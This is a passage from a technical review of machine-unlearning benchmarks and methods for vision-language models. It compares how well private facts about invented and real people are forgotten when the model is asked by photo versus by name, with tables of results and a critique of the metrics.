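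Dontsov and colleagues did include a reference model. They fine-tuned LLaVA on all the invented authors and then unlearned some of them from the text, the pictures or both. In the table below, a lower score means that the model retains less of the forget set. The original model scores 0.35 and the reference model 0.19. LLMU combines gradient ascent, refusal training and a penalty for drifting from the original model on the retain set.

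| Method | Text only | Pictures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Refusal training (IDK) | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| DPO | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| SCRUB | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

Unlearning text alone was not enough, and four of the five methods left the model with a higher score than the original. Dontsov and colleagues conclude that unlearning text and images together works better than unlearning either alone, but their results support this only for LLMU and refusal training, not for DPO. The 0.00 in the last row means the model collapsed, since its score on the retain set also fell to zero.

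The differences between the columns may be partly noise. When text and pictures are unlearned together, LLMU scores 0.33 in this table but 0.25 in another table in *CLEAR*, and DPO scores 0.28 here but 0.22 there. For gradient difference, one table shows complete collapse and the other shows almost no effect.

The score can also mislead. It is the harmonic mean of ROUGE-L, the probability of the right option in multiple choice, and a measure of whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than false ones. A harmonic mean stays close to its lowest component. If the other two are 0.6 and ROUGE-L drops to 0.05, the result is 0.13, even though the model's probabilities still favour the right answer as strongly as before. The score also pools different kinds of question, so it can't show whether a remaining fact is retrieved by face or by name.

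Dontsov and colleagues also compare each model directly with the reference. The score is 1 minus the distance between the two models' distributions of the true-against-false measure, so a perfect match scores 1. The original model, which has forgotten nothing, scores 0.85, and none of the unlearned models scores higher. The comparison is therefore of little use, because it barely separates the reference from a model that still has the facts.

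### A refusal under attack

FIUBench has a learning stage and an unlearning stage, and Ma and colleagues checked that the first had worked before starting the second. GPT-4o mini graded two models' answers close to zero before fine-tuning, and at 85.8 and 82.1 out of 100 afterwards. ROUGE-L would have been a poor check, because LLaVA-Phi, the smaller model, scored 53.6 on it before learning anything about the invented people. Its sentences already had the expected form.

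In the second stage the model has to forget 20 of the 400 people. Besides the original questions, Ma and colleagues use two privacy attacks. One rewords each question three times. The other is membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's probabilities whether it trained on a given text. It takes the set $T$ of the least probable words (strictly, word pieces) in an answer $a$ and averages their log-probabilities:

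$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}\log p(a_i \mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}).$$

A model that was never trained on Dorte's address should assign a low probability to at least the street name. If it assigns a fairly high probability to even the least likely words in the address, it was probably trained on the answer.

These are the results for LLaVA-Phi. The first two columns give the percentage of private keywords in the replies, the third gives the membership score, and the last combines several measures of how well the model still works.

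| Method | Original questions | Reworded questions | Membership score | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 13.3 | 14.7 | 12.3 | 88.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 14.0 | 15.4 | 13.0 | 42.5 |
| Gradient difference | 18.9 | 19.0 | 12.6 | 61.6 |
| KL minimisation | 41.2 | 46.8 | 42.1 | 78.2 |
| Refusal training | 6.9 | 6.8 | 64.2 | 64.5 |

After refusal training, the model gave fewer private keywords than the reference, which is a warning sign because the reference could only guess. Rewording the questions made no difference. But the model's membership score was five times that of the reference, and Ma and colleagues conclude that refusal training doesn't truly remove the knowledge.

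That conclusion is sound if they computed the score on the recorded private answers. But their definition refers to "the generated answer", which could also mean the model's own reply. A refusal the model had been trained to give would then score high whether or not the model retained the private facts.

Gradient ascent came close to the reference on all three measures of forgetting, but left the model less than half as useful as the reference. Gradient difference did almost as well on forgetting and reduced usefulness less. Both methods used the exact questions and answers the model had learned. A company might have only the person's details, so Ma and colleagues also tried gradient difference on descriptions written from those details. With these descriptions, the membership score stayed at 50.1.

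They also varied which parts of the model the gradient difference method could change. Training only the connector lowered the membership score to 12.6, almost the reference's level. This is association removal, because text doesn't pass through the connector. But every FIUBench question includes a photo, so the result looks like full success.

### One fact, two questions

MLLMU-Bench has questions that show a person's photo and questions that give only the name, but the two sets need not cover the same facts. If a model fails half of each set, the share of facts it fails both ways could be anything from zero to 50%. *UMU-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts every fact into both forms. It covers 500 invented and 153 real people, with multiple-choice, fill-in and free-answer tasks for each person.

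Wang and colleagues also score what they call modality alignment, which is how consistently a model forgets or keeps the same fact across the two forms of question. A model is inconsistent about Dorte's birthplace if it answers "Odense" when shown the photo but not when given the name, or the reverse. A model that still gives every fact both ways scores high without having forgotten anything. A collapsed model that gives none of the facts is also consistent, so the score is useful only alongside the plain accuracies.

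Wang and colleagues found misalignment throughout the existing methods. They also compared three kinds of training and found that text-only unlearning worked best on text questions, unlearning with images worked best on questions with images, and a mixture improved both. These results agree with the multiple-choice results from MLLMU-Bench, but not with its fill-in and free-answer results, where text-only unlearning did best on everything. Giving nearly all the weight in the mixture to one kind of input made training unstable.

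### Can the model still see?

If a model fails every question that uses Dorte's photo to ask for a private fact, it may have lost the fact, lost the link from her face to the fact, or lost the ability to make out a face. Asking "What colour is her hair?" about the same photo helps rule out the last possibility, because a model that can see the picture can answer without knowing who she is.

In *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025) built this control into S-MLLMUn Bench, a set of 1,000 invented people. They separately score image memory (private facts asked about with the picture), text memory (private facts asked about without it) and image understanding (questions the picture itself answers). Each profile also includes a medical photograph of an eye. The models learn the facts from questions in a fixed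 format, then answer reworded questions in the test. For unlearning, the researchers supply the whole forget set but only an equally small part of the retain set, because a real developer would rarely have all the data that a model should keep.

In *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning*, Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark on two recent models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-E4B. The table shows their results for Qwen after it was trained to forget 100 of the 1,000 people. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 10.

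| Method | Image memory, forget set | Text memory, forget set | Image understanding, forget set | Image memory, retain set | Text memory, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the facts | 0.3 | 0.2 | 7.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| After learning, before unlearning | 9.0 | 8.7 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| Gradient difference | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Refusal training (IDK) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
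| SMFA | 1.0 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| UNDIAL | 4.6 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| ASU | 6.9 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| FPD | 1.4 | 1.1 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 6.1 |

Gradient difference returns image memory to its level from before the model learned the facts. But image understanding also falls from 7.8 to 0.5, so the model would have failed the photo questions whether or not it still held the facts. Its low text memory isn't good evidence of removal either, because its replies are mostly meaningless and score 2.0 out of 10 for coherence.

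After refusal training, the model's replies are coherent, with a score of 7.6, but its image understanding is down to 2.9, probably because it has also learned to say "I don't know" to harmless questions about a picture. Zeng and colleagues proposed SMFA to limit this. It starts with refusal training, then trains a second copy of the model on a few retain examples and cancels the large weight changes from refusal training that conflict with those in the second copy. Retain-set memory is much better than with refusal training alone, but text memory of the forget set remains at 3.2, compared with 1.0 for image memory. By exact match, the model still gives 30.5% of the facts when asked by name and 8.9% when shown the picture, a difference that a test with only photos would have missed.

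The last three methods train the model to imitate an altered copy of itself. UNDIAL lowers the probability of private words in the copy's predictions. ASU flattens the copy's attention, which sets how much each part of the input affects each word. FPD, Gu and colleagues' own method, switches off the strongest activations in the copy's feed-forward layers, which seem to store much of its factual knowledge. It does this at the image positions for photo questions, and at the names and other key words in the question and answer for text questions.

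An altered copy that still holds the facts may pass them on to a model trained on its predictions. To test this, Gu and colleagues trained a fresh model, which had never been trained on the invented people, on the altered copy's predictions and asked it the private questions. The fresh model learned 43% of the text facts with an incomplete version of FPD, which did not alter the activations for the answer, and 8% with the full version. The unlearned models kept 38% and 7.7%, so most of what remained after unlearning probably came from the altered copy's predictions, which they were trained to imitate.

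FPD gives the best combination in the table, but the results don't show whether it removes the facts. By exact match, its model produces 9.1% of the forget-set facts with the photo and 7.2% without it. The model from before learning produces almost none, but it is not a retrained reference because it has not trained on the other 900 people either. In FIUBench, training on other invented people was enough for the reference to match 13.3% of the private keywords. Some or all of FPD's 9.1% could likewise be guesses.

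Attacks also recovered more facts than single questions did. On Gemma, with 5% of the people to be forgotten, ordinary questions still recovered 6–7% of the facts after FPD. When Gu and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, only 7.0% of the answers contained the fact, but 16.0% of the questions had at least one answer that did. After SMFA, 68.0% of the questions did. Refusal training had the lowest rate, at 11.1%, but its model also scored worst on two general tests of vision and reasoning.

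A model can keep good image understanding even when unlearning wasn't selective. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-OneVision, the pruning method MANU cut image memory about equally for the people it should forget (from 7.5 to 4.0) and those it should keep (from 7.7 to 3.8), while image understanding stayed above 6. MANU and refusal training also damaged the understanding of eye photographs much more than that of faces. Because a model can describe Dorte's hair correctly without recognising her, the image-understanding control can't separate a lost fact from a lost link between face and fact. Testers need the text-memory score to do that.

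### Should the name still give the answer?

So far, a correct answer to a question that names the person has counted as a failure of unlearning. Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MMUnlearner*, count it as a success, because they think unlearning in a vision-language model should remove what the model learned from pictures of a person and leave the knowledge in its language model alone. They require the model to fail questions that depend on recognising the person in a picture, but still answer other questions about pictures and text questions about the same person.

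Their method restricts gradient difference to selected weights. For each weight $i$ they compute $S_i$, the squared gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the weight matters for a set of questions. They do this for the forget set's photo questions, $T$, and for everything the model should preserve, $P$, including text questions about the people in the forget set. The push to forget acts on a weight only if

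$$\frac{S_i(T)}{S_i(P)} \ge 1.$$

A weight that matters more for answering "Odense" to Dorte's name than to her photo is therefore off limits.

Huo and colleagues illustrate the result with Anika Graves, an invented architect from MLLMU-Bench born in 1985. Models unlearned with four older methods still answer "architect" when shown Graves's photo and asked for the profession, while a model unlearned with Huo and colleagues' method answers "marine biologist". When asked about Graves by name, the models unlearned with the older methods give 1992 as the year of birth, and Huo and colleagues' model gives 1985.

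| Answer | If only the visual link should go | If the facts should go |
|---|---|---|
| "Architect", to the photo | Failure | Failure |
| "Marine biologist", to the photo | Success | Success |
| "1992", to the name | Failure | Success |
| "1985", to the name | Success | Failure |

By Huo and colleagues' standard, their method does best on both questions. For someone who wanted the birth year deleted, the answer 1985 is a leak, and the older methods did better on that question. The example also asks for a different fact in each kind of question, so unlike UMU-Bench's paired questions, it does not show whether the model would still give Graves's profession when asked by name or birth year when asked by photo.

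On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method clearly lowered photo accuracy on MLLMU-Bench, from 45.8% to 31.2%, while the best older method lowered it only to 40.0%. The evidence that it protects text knowledge is weaker. Accuracy on questions that gave the person's name fell from 38.4% to 34.2%, compared with 33.6% for three of the older methods. In a separate test, Huo and colleagues changed only the vision encoder, and accuracy by name still fell to 33.0%. Text doesn't pass through the vision encoder, so something other than forgetting must be able to shift these scores by about five points. The difference between methods on text questions is larger on CLEAR, where ROUGE-L fell from 0.367 to 0.348 with their method and to 0.285 or lower with the others.

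Cutting only the visual link keeps a public figure's biography available to people who ask by name, but it also keeps a private person's address available. Liu and colleagues want all knowledge of the person removed except the name, which they treat as public. Dontsov and colleagues want the model to fail on both the biography and the face.

The disagreement affects how to read published results. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) uses MLLMU-Bench but counts higher accuracy on questions by name as better, the opposite of the benchmark's original scoring. The two aims also require different reference models. Huo and colleagues want a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the pictures, so their reference would be trained on Graves's biography as text but not on the photo questions. Someone who wants the facts deleted needs a reference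 trained on neither. *ASRU* (2026) defines the task as forgetting knowledge paired with images, but its ideal is a model never trained on the forget set. Whether that model should be able to give Graves's birth year then depends on whether the forget set included the text questions about Graves.

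## Forgetting through one kind of input and testing through the other

A company that agrees to make a model forget Dorte Vinkel may have only her name and address, or only the photo she sent. Liu, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, UNLINK-VL, to measure how far forgetting carries over from one kind of input to the other. They choose text or picture input separately for training and for testing, which gives four combinations.

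### The same fact with and without a name

UNLINK-VL uses 250 real subjects, including people, landmarks, organisations, countries, films and games. Liu, Chen and colleagues kept only subjects that two model families, Qwen3-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision, recognised both by name and by picture. They took facts about each subject from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote every question twice, once naming the subject and once referring to an image. For example, "What is Taylor Swift's place of birth?" is paired with "What is the place of birth of the person in the image?", and the answer to both is West Reading.

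The forget set has 11,906 questions in both forms, and the retain set has 20,351 questions about 500 other subjects. Each subject in the forget set has two pictures, one for unlearning and one for testing.

The training data are short passages that state the facts. The text version names the subject, and the picture version comes with a photo and says "the person in the picture" instead. The unlearning methods are gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO), refusal training and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which here trains the model to prefer a false version of each passage. The researchers ran each method twice, once changing all the weights and once with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. All the passages are about the 250 targets, so nothing in the training helps the model keep what it knows about the other subjects.

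Nobody can retrain Qwen3-VL without these facts, so the comparison is with the model's own earlier scores. If accuracy falls from $a$ to $b$, the relative loss is

$$\frac{a-b}{a}.$$

With NPO on all weights, text training lowered the 8-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy on named questions from 85.1% to 49.8%, a relative loss of 41.5%. Its accuracy on picture questions fell only from 82.6% to 71.0%, a relative loss of 14.0%. The relative loss was therefore 27.4 points smaller on picture questions, calculated before rounding. Picture training lowered accuracy on picture questions from 82.6% to 45.2%, a relative loss of 45.3%. It lowered accuracy on named questions from 85.1% to 62.9%, a relative loss of 26.1%, which is 19.2 points smaller.

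The other methods gave the same ordering. Across all eight combinations of method and weights, the penalty averaged 21.2 points for text training and 12.2 for picture training. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that picture training transfers better to text than text training does to pictures.

Because the two tests cover the same facts, the gap between their scores also gives the minimum number of facts that the model retained but could recall from only one kind of input. After text training, it answered 71.0% of the questions from a picture and 49.8% from a name, so it must have recalled at least 21.2% of the facts, about 2,500, only from the picture. After picture training, it recalled at least 17.7%, about 2,100, only from the name.

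Part of this could be a difference in how often the models guess, since the text-trained models often answered "I do not know" when given a name. But guessing doesn't explain answers like those to the Taylor Swift question. After text training with NPO on all weights, the model answered that it didn't know the exact location when given her name, but answered "West Reading" when given her picture.

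### Retained facts fell as far as forgotten ones

The 14.0% loss on picture questions after text training may reflect general damage to the model's handling of those questions, not weak transfer of forgetting. Accuracy on them fell about as much for the facts the model should keep (11.9 percentage points, to 68.9%) as for the facts it should forget (11.6 points, to 71.0%).

The drop on the forget set minus the drop on the retain set roughly measures how selective each method was. The table gives this difference, in percentage points, for the two combinations that use one kind of input for forgetting and the other for testing. A figure near or below zero means there is no sign of selective forgetting.

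| Method | Trained by text, tested by picture | Trained by picture, tested by text |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, all weights | −8.6 | 1.0 |
| Gradient ascent, LoRA | −4.4 | 3.0 |
| DPO, all weights | −1.1 | 8.2 |
| DPO, LoRA | 0.9 | 7.4 |
| NPO, all weights | −0.3 | 9.7 |
| NPO, LoRA | 1.9 | 10.2 |
| Refusal training, all weights | 0.9 | 10.9 |
| Refusal training, LoRA | 2.6 | 10.3 |

When training and testing used the same input, the same subtraction gives an average of 14.3 points for text and 15.9 for pictures. So about half of the selective forgetting from picture training carried over to the named questions (7.6 points on average), while almost none of the selective forgetting from text training carried over to the pictures. This asymmetry is larger than in the published penalties because those don't subtract the losses on retained facts.

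The subtraction is crude because the retained subjects are related to the targets. Some of their losses may be forgetting that spread from the targets, and subtracting those losses would hide a little real transfer. Differences of a point or two also mean little when all the questions in the forget set concern 250 subjects. To check further for general damage, Liu, Chen and colleagues ran the LoRA versions on ten standard benchmarks. Most scores were nearly unchanged, though gradient ascent lost almost six points on science questions. Those results don't cover the versions with all weights changed, which lost the most retained facts.

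A larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, which the researchers trained only with LoRA, behaved in much the same way. With NPO, it lost 24.4% of its accuracy on names and 8.3% on pictures after text training, and 26.9% on pictures and 16.6% on names after picture training. Subtracting the losses on retained facts leaves 1.1 points that carried over from text to pictures and 8.5 from pictures to text. With the same method, the 8-billion-weight model lost slightly more in all four combinations.

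### Rewording the question or adding a step

UNLINK-VL also has a reworded version of every question in the forget set, written by GPT-4o, and 3,398 two-step questions. A two-step question goes through one fact to reach another. For Dorte it might be "In which country is the town where Dorte Vinkel was born?", which a model can answer by way of Odense without ever having to say "Odense". These are the relative losses for the 8-billion-weight model with NPO on all weights:

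| Trained by | Tested by | Original question | Reworded | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 41.5% | 32.2% | 23.8% |
| Text | Picture | 14.0% | 12.6% | 7.6% |
| Picture | Picture | 45.3% | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| Picture | Text | 26.1% | 19.1% | 17.1% |

Before unlearning, the reworded questions were slightly harder for the model than the originals. After unlearning, they were easier in every combination of training and test input except training with text and testing with pictures. When both training and testing used text, the model answered 55.6% of the reworded questions correctly and 49.8% of the originals, so for at least about 690 facts it gave the correct answer only to the reworded question. Replacing the name with a picture undid far more of the forgetting than rewording did.

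Testing only one rewording of each question probably understates the problem. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a study of text-only models, used paraphrases from three language models, and some paraphrases elicited an answer when the original question did not. More attempts also produce more lucky guesses, so a reference model would need the same number of tries. *Unlearning That Lasts* also warns that a model can easily guess the answers to yes-or-no questions.

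The two-step results are harder to interpret because a two-step question can often be answered without the exact fact. Liu, Chen and colleagues take the results as a sign that the model can recover a forgotten fact by reasoning through related ones, and sometimes it probably can. But one of their text-trained models gave Taylor Swift's birthplace as Lancaster, which is wrong but is also in Pennsylvania. That model could correctly name the state where she was born without having recovered West Reading, her actual birthplace. There are also no two-step questions about the retained subjects, so we can't tell how much of the smaller loss comes from the form of the question.

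Better evidence would track individual facts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) comes closer to this. It applies three recovery methods to unlearned models and counts how often the lost answers return. For five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, answers to multi-step questions returned more often than answers to direct questions in most of the models tested.

### How the model learned the fact in the first place

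Liu, Chen and colleagues could not control whether Qwen3-VL had learned a fact from captions, articles or pictures. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues controlled this by inventing 100 people. They generated photos and written descriptions of each person's appearance, then trained Gemma-3-4B to give the person's name from either the photos or the descriptions. The fact under test is the name.

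Learning was lopsided in the same direction as unlearning in UNLINK-VL. Models trained on photos gave the right name for every new photo and for 62% to 68% of the descriptions. Models trained on descriptions gave the right name for every new description but for only 35% or 36% of the photos. These models had also learned a "favorite number" for each person. Using a different photo or description in each pass over the data raised accuracy on both kinds of test but hardly changed the ratio between the two scores. Moving to models with 12 and 27 billion weights had the same effect. Adding captioned pictures of similar invented people narrowed the gap, but adding captioned pictures of ordinary scenes did not.

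Wen and colleagues first tried to make the model forget with gradient ascent, but this damaged it too much. They then trained it further with a wrong name for each person and measured how often it still gave the old one. When the model had learned the names from photos and the new training also used photos, accuracy fell by similar proportions for photos and descriptions. The same happened when both stages used descriptions. When the model had learned from photos and the new training used descriptions, accuracy fell on descriptions, but the model still gave most of the old names when shown photos. When it had learned from descriptions and the new training used photos, it kept more of the old names for descriptions than for photos.

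This suggests that a developer should unlearn a fact through the kind of input from which the model learned it. The advice is hard to follow for pre-trained models, and it doesn't fit UNLINK-VL's results well. Models presumably learn most birthplaces and release dates from text, so unlearning through text should have worked about equally for names and pictures, but it plainly didn't. However, Wen and colleagues replaced the link between someone's looks and a name, while UNLINK-VL tries to delete what the model knows about a subject it has identified.

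Their favourite-number results also show that a model can fail a probe for a fact it has learned, even before any unlearning. One model learned both the name and the number of each person from photos. It then gave the right number for every photo but for only 7% of the names. A tester who asked by name would conclude that the model had never learned the numbers.

Two-step questions produced a similar failure. Another model had learned to go from a description to a name with 100% accuracy and from a name to a number with 99% accuracy. When asked for the number that went with a description, it was right 11% of the time. Failure on a two-step question is therefore weak evidence that either fact is missing, unless the model could answer that question before unlearning. When the model learned the first link from photos instead of descriptions, accuracy on the combined question was 65%.

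### Unlearning only the language model

A developer could also take the language model out, make it forget using text alone, and reconnect it to the vision encoder. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning*, report that the forgotten information can return when the full model is given a picture. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B to label internet memes as hateful or not, then tried to make each model forget the labels for a group of memes with similar wording.

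The clearest example is InternVL, which after NPO labelled 39.4% of the target memes correctly from their text alone and 73.3% when it was also given the pictures. On the retained memes, adding the pictures raised accuracy only from 63.0% to 67.7%, so a general benefit from seeing the pictures can't explain the much larger gain on the target memes.

But this is weak evidence about private facts. Dorte's photo only tells the model who she is, while the picture in a meme is part of what makes it hateful, so even a model that had never seen these memes could use the picture to label them. Before any unlearning, the fine-tuned Qwen model correctly labelled about 81% of memes that were not in its training set, so a retrained reference might well score above 73.3% on the target group. The effect was reversed on a second collection, memes about Covid, where InternVL's score on the targets fell from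 35.3% with text to 8.9% with pictures. But its score on retained memes also dropped, from 53.3% to 23.3%, which looks like collapse.

It is also unclear how the researchers trained these comparison models. The column headings describe text training, the discussion describes a loss computed through the whole vision-language model, and Qwen's scores appear again in a table on unlearning from the image side. The claim that text-only forgetting was reversed is plausible, but these scores don't establish it.

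Liu, Duan and colleagues' own method prepares the language model before any deletion request arrives. Let $\theta$ be its starting weights and $\theta_K$ the weights after $K$ steps of text-only unlearning. The method puts the changed language model back with the frozen vision parts $\phi$ and computes

$$L(\theta)=\lambda_f L_f(\theta_K,\phi)+\lambda_r L_r(\theta_K,\phi),$$

where $L_f$ is low when the full model fails on the target memes with their pictures, $L_r$ is low when it succeeds on the others, and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance. The method then adjusts $\theta$, the starting point, to lower this loss. After many rounds with different targets, a few steps of text training should be enough to make the full model forget with pictures as well. The researchers used four steps in each round.

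On the hateful memes, this brought InternVL's accuracy on the targets down to 5.8% with text and 18.2% with pictures, while accuracy on retained memes with pictures was 83.4%. The paper counts the low scores as success, but there are only two possible labels, so 5.8% is far worse than guessing. Unless most of the replies were unreadable, the model was picking the wrong label almost every time for the target memes and usually the right one for the rest. To do that, it has to tell the two groups apart, and a model that had never trained on the targets wouldn't be expected to.

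### Why the stronger direction differs between studies

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained three vision-language models to refuse harmful requests and found the opposite asymmetry. Text training carried over well to images in all three models, while image training carried over less well to text, and how well varied by model.

One likely reason is that the training targets differ in breadth. Refusing harmful requests is a broad habit that requests on similar themes can trigger, whether they arrive as text or as pictures, while forgetting Dorte's birthplace has to affect one fact about one person. Refusal alone doesn't seem to make text training transfer, because refusal training in UNLINK-VL left at most 2.6 points of selective forgetting on picture questions.

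Balaji and colleagues also used different collections of requests for text and image training, and separate tests for each direction, so some of the asymmetry they found could come from one test being harder than the other. UNLINK-VL avoids this by keeping the facts the same and changing only how the question identifies the subject.

Architecture clearly affects how much carries over, but it doesn't explain the reversal well. In the LLaVA models, an edit to the early layers that look up facts about a name might not affect answers to picture questions. But Venhoff and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL uses mostly the same layers for names and pictures. If its successor Qwen3-VL works the same way, deleting a fact through text should have deleted it for pictures too. It didn't, which suggests that text training mostly taught the model a new response to the name, though Liu, Chen and colleagues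 did not look inside the model to check.

If so, letting the model reason before it answers may change the result of a picture test. Venhoff and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on picture questions from 28% to 43%. A model that first writes "this is Taylor Swift" has turned the picture question into a question about a name, and any block created by the text training could then stop it from answering. A tester would have to try the pictures both with and without reasoning.

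Results can be opposite even with the same model and real people. *PPU-Bench* (Guang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) also used Qwen3-VL-8B, with 500 public figures whose biographies the model already knew. The forget set consists of questions with pictures, and each fact is tested both by picture and by name. In one setting, the model has to forget everything about 30% of the people. In another, it has to forget only the sensitive facts about each person, such as health or legal troubles, and keep the rest. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy before and after unlearning with gradient difference.

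| What the model should forget | Forget set, by picture | Forget set, by name | Retain set, by picture | Retain set, by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about some people | 60.4% → 14.0% | 60.0% → 62.3% | 62.1% → 62.7% | 62.3% → 64.6% |
| Only sensitive facts | 65.3% → 34.8% | 60.2% → 31.2% | 59.9% → 64.4% | 62.3% → 65.4% |

In the first setting, none of the forgetting carried over to the name, which is association removal. Chew and colleagues report an equally sharp split for RMU on the same model. In the second setting, nearly all of the forgetting carried over. Guang and colleagues found the same contrast between settings with MMUnlearner, Huo and colleagues' method. Gradient difference also produced it on a second model, Gemma3-12B, although there the second setting also lowered the model's score on a general benchmark by 20 points.

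A likely explanation is that the two settings allow different shortcuts. If the model must forget every fact about Dorte, it can satisfy the training by no longer recognising her face. If it must still give her profession when shown the same photo, it has to keep recognising her, so the training has to act on the facts themselves. Guang and colleagues likewise conclude that unlearning a whole person mainly suppresses visual identity.

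They also replaced the photos with new ones of the same people, and this brought back the most in the setting where the model had to forget everything about a person. Their measure of recovery is

$$\frac{R_{\text{attack}}-R_{\text{before}}}{R_{\text{before}}},$$

where $R$ is the ROUGE-L score on the forget set before and after the change of photo. It exaggerates small recoveries when forgetting has gone far. A rise from 0.15 to 0.30 counts as 100%, and a rise from 0.60 to 0.75 as 25%.

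The shortcut doesn't explain the result in UNLINK-VL, where the model also had to forget whole subjects, yet about half of the selective forgetting from pictures carried over to names. The retain set, which gradient difference uses and UNLINK-VL lacks, doesn't explain the difference in results either. Guang and colleagues also tested NPO, which had no retain term, and accuracy by name fell by 6.1 points on the forget set and 6.2 on the retain set, so no selective forgetting carried over to names. The remaining differences include the wording of the training examples, the length of training and the kinds of subject, since UNLINK-VL has landmarks and films as well as people.

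The size of the gap also depends on the method. In *Erase Persona, Forget Lore* (2026), a benchmark of copyrighted characters and logos, gradient ascent and KL minimisation seemed effective on text questions but much less effective when the questions included an image. Gradient difference and DPO showed almost no gap, because they caused almost no forgetting with either kind of question.

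## Nine methods compared by picture, name, multiple choice and free text

Studies that disagree about how far forgetting spreads usually also use different facts, models and training settings, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the unlearning method. Chew and colleagues therefore ran nine methods on the same facts, tuned each method separately and scored every unlearned model in six ways. Their benchmark, GEMMU, covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that the models had already learned about in pre-training.

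Each of these concepts belongs entirely to the forget set or the retain set. The researchers use five photos of each concept for unlearning and ten others for testing. They also reword the test questions, and the multiple-choice questions can have new wrong options. Each question either shows a photo or gives the concept's name, and the model chooses among four options, fills in a missing word or answers freely. The two kinds of input and three formats give the six scores. The researchers use accuracy to score multiple-choice and missing-word questions, and ROUGE-L, on a scale of 0 to 100, to score free answers.

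Each method needs separate tuning because the methods work best at very different learning rates (the size of each training step). On LLaVA-1.5-7B, RMU clearly beat KL minimisation at a rate of $10^{-5}$, where KL minimisation seemed to have no effect. At $5\times10^{-5}$, KL minimisation did much better than RMU. Chew and colleagues tried four rates for each method that needs one and kept the rate with the largest gap between retain and forget scores on the training examples. In 11 of these 16 searches, they chose the highest rate they tried, so an even higher one might have worked better. For instance, KL minimisation hardly changed Qwen3-VL-8B, but the search on that model stopped at $2\times10^{-5}$.

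The published scores average over the four categories, so people count for only a quarter of each score. A method that worked on fruit but failed on people could still score well. Each result also comes from a single random seed, so differences of a few points mean little.

### Photos the model has not seen

A model can learn not to answer about the five photos used in unlearning and still answer about a sixth. Chew and colleagues found that testing on the training photos made unlearning look better. In their example, the model scored lower on the forget set and higher on the retain set when tested on training examples instead of new ones. These differences were much larger for questions with pictures than for questions with names. Dorte Vinkel's name is always spelled the same way, but her face looks different depending on the angle, the light and her age.

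Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, give numbers for such a gap. Their method lowers the probability of the words that carry the private answer, and also trains the model to say that it doesn't have the information. They tested it on MLLMU-Bench, including its new photos and reworded questions. These are their results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

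| | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, training examples | 61.7% | 5.0% |
| Multiple choice, new examples | 60.8% | 40.0% |
| ROUGE-L of free answers, training examples | 0.613 | 0.080 |
| ROUGE-L of free answers, new examples | 0.354 | 0.329 |

Forgetting looks almost complete on the training examples, but the free-text answers to new examples hardly changed. On new examples, the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 49.2% to 7.5%, but the ROUGE-L score of its free-text answers rose slightly, from 0.319 to 0.348. Chen and colleagues also tried jailbreaks, rewordings and other attacks on the larger model and recovered nothing, but they ran these on the forget set, where the method had already done best.

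GEMMU avoids this mistake in its final scores but not entirely in its tuning. Chew and colleagues had only five training photos per concept and couldn't hold any out for choosing the settings, so they used training scores instead. That can favour settings that suit those five photos particularly well.

### Picture against name

RMU shows the clearest difference between asking by picture and asking by name. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the three scores for forgotten concepts by picture fell from 88.82, 82.61 and 42.11 before unlearning to 2.48, 1.66 and 4.02 after RMU. Their total fell 96.2%, from 213.54 to 8.16. The total of the three scores by name fell 1.9%, from 224.18 to 220.01.

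Chew and colleagues call this association removal, an idea they take from Huo and colleagues. When scores by picture and by name both fall, they say the method has removed the whole concept. The table shows their labels and the fall in the combined scores on Qwen. The two columns for retained concepts come from the same calculation, applied to the published retain scores. A negative number means the scores rose.

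| Method | Forgotten, by picture | Forgotten, by name | Retained, by picture | Retained, by name | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 96.2% | 1.9% | 4.6% | 1.5% | Association |
| SCRUB | 97.5% | 58.5% | 0.7% | −11.0% | Association |
| Refusal training | 64.6% | 38.0% | 11.1% | 1.3% | Association |
| Gradient difference | 93.3% | 86.1% | 18.4% | 10.7% | Whole concept |
| MANU | 50.5% | 56.8% | 19.6% | 25.3% | Whole concept |
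| Gradient ascent | 50.3% | 49.6% | 52.5% | 47.1% | Whole concept |
| Negative preference optimisation | 56.1% | 46.2% | 57.6% | 46.1% | Whole concept |
| LLMU | 34.1% | 32.1% | 32.8% | 27.6% | Whole concept |
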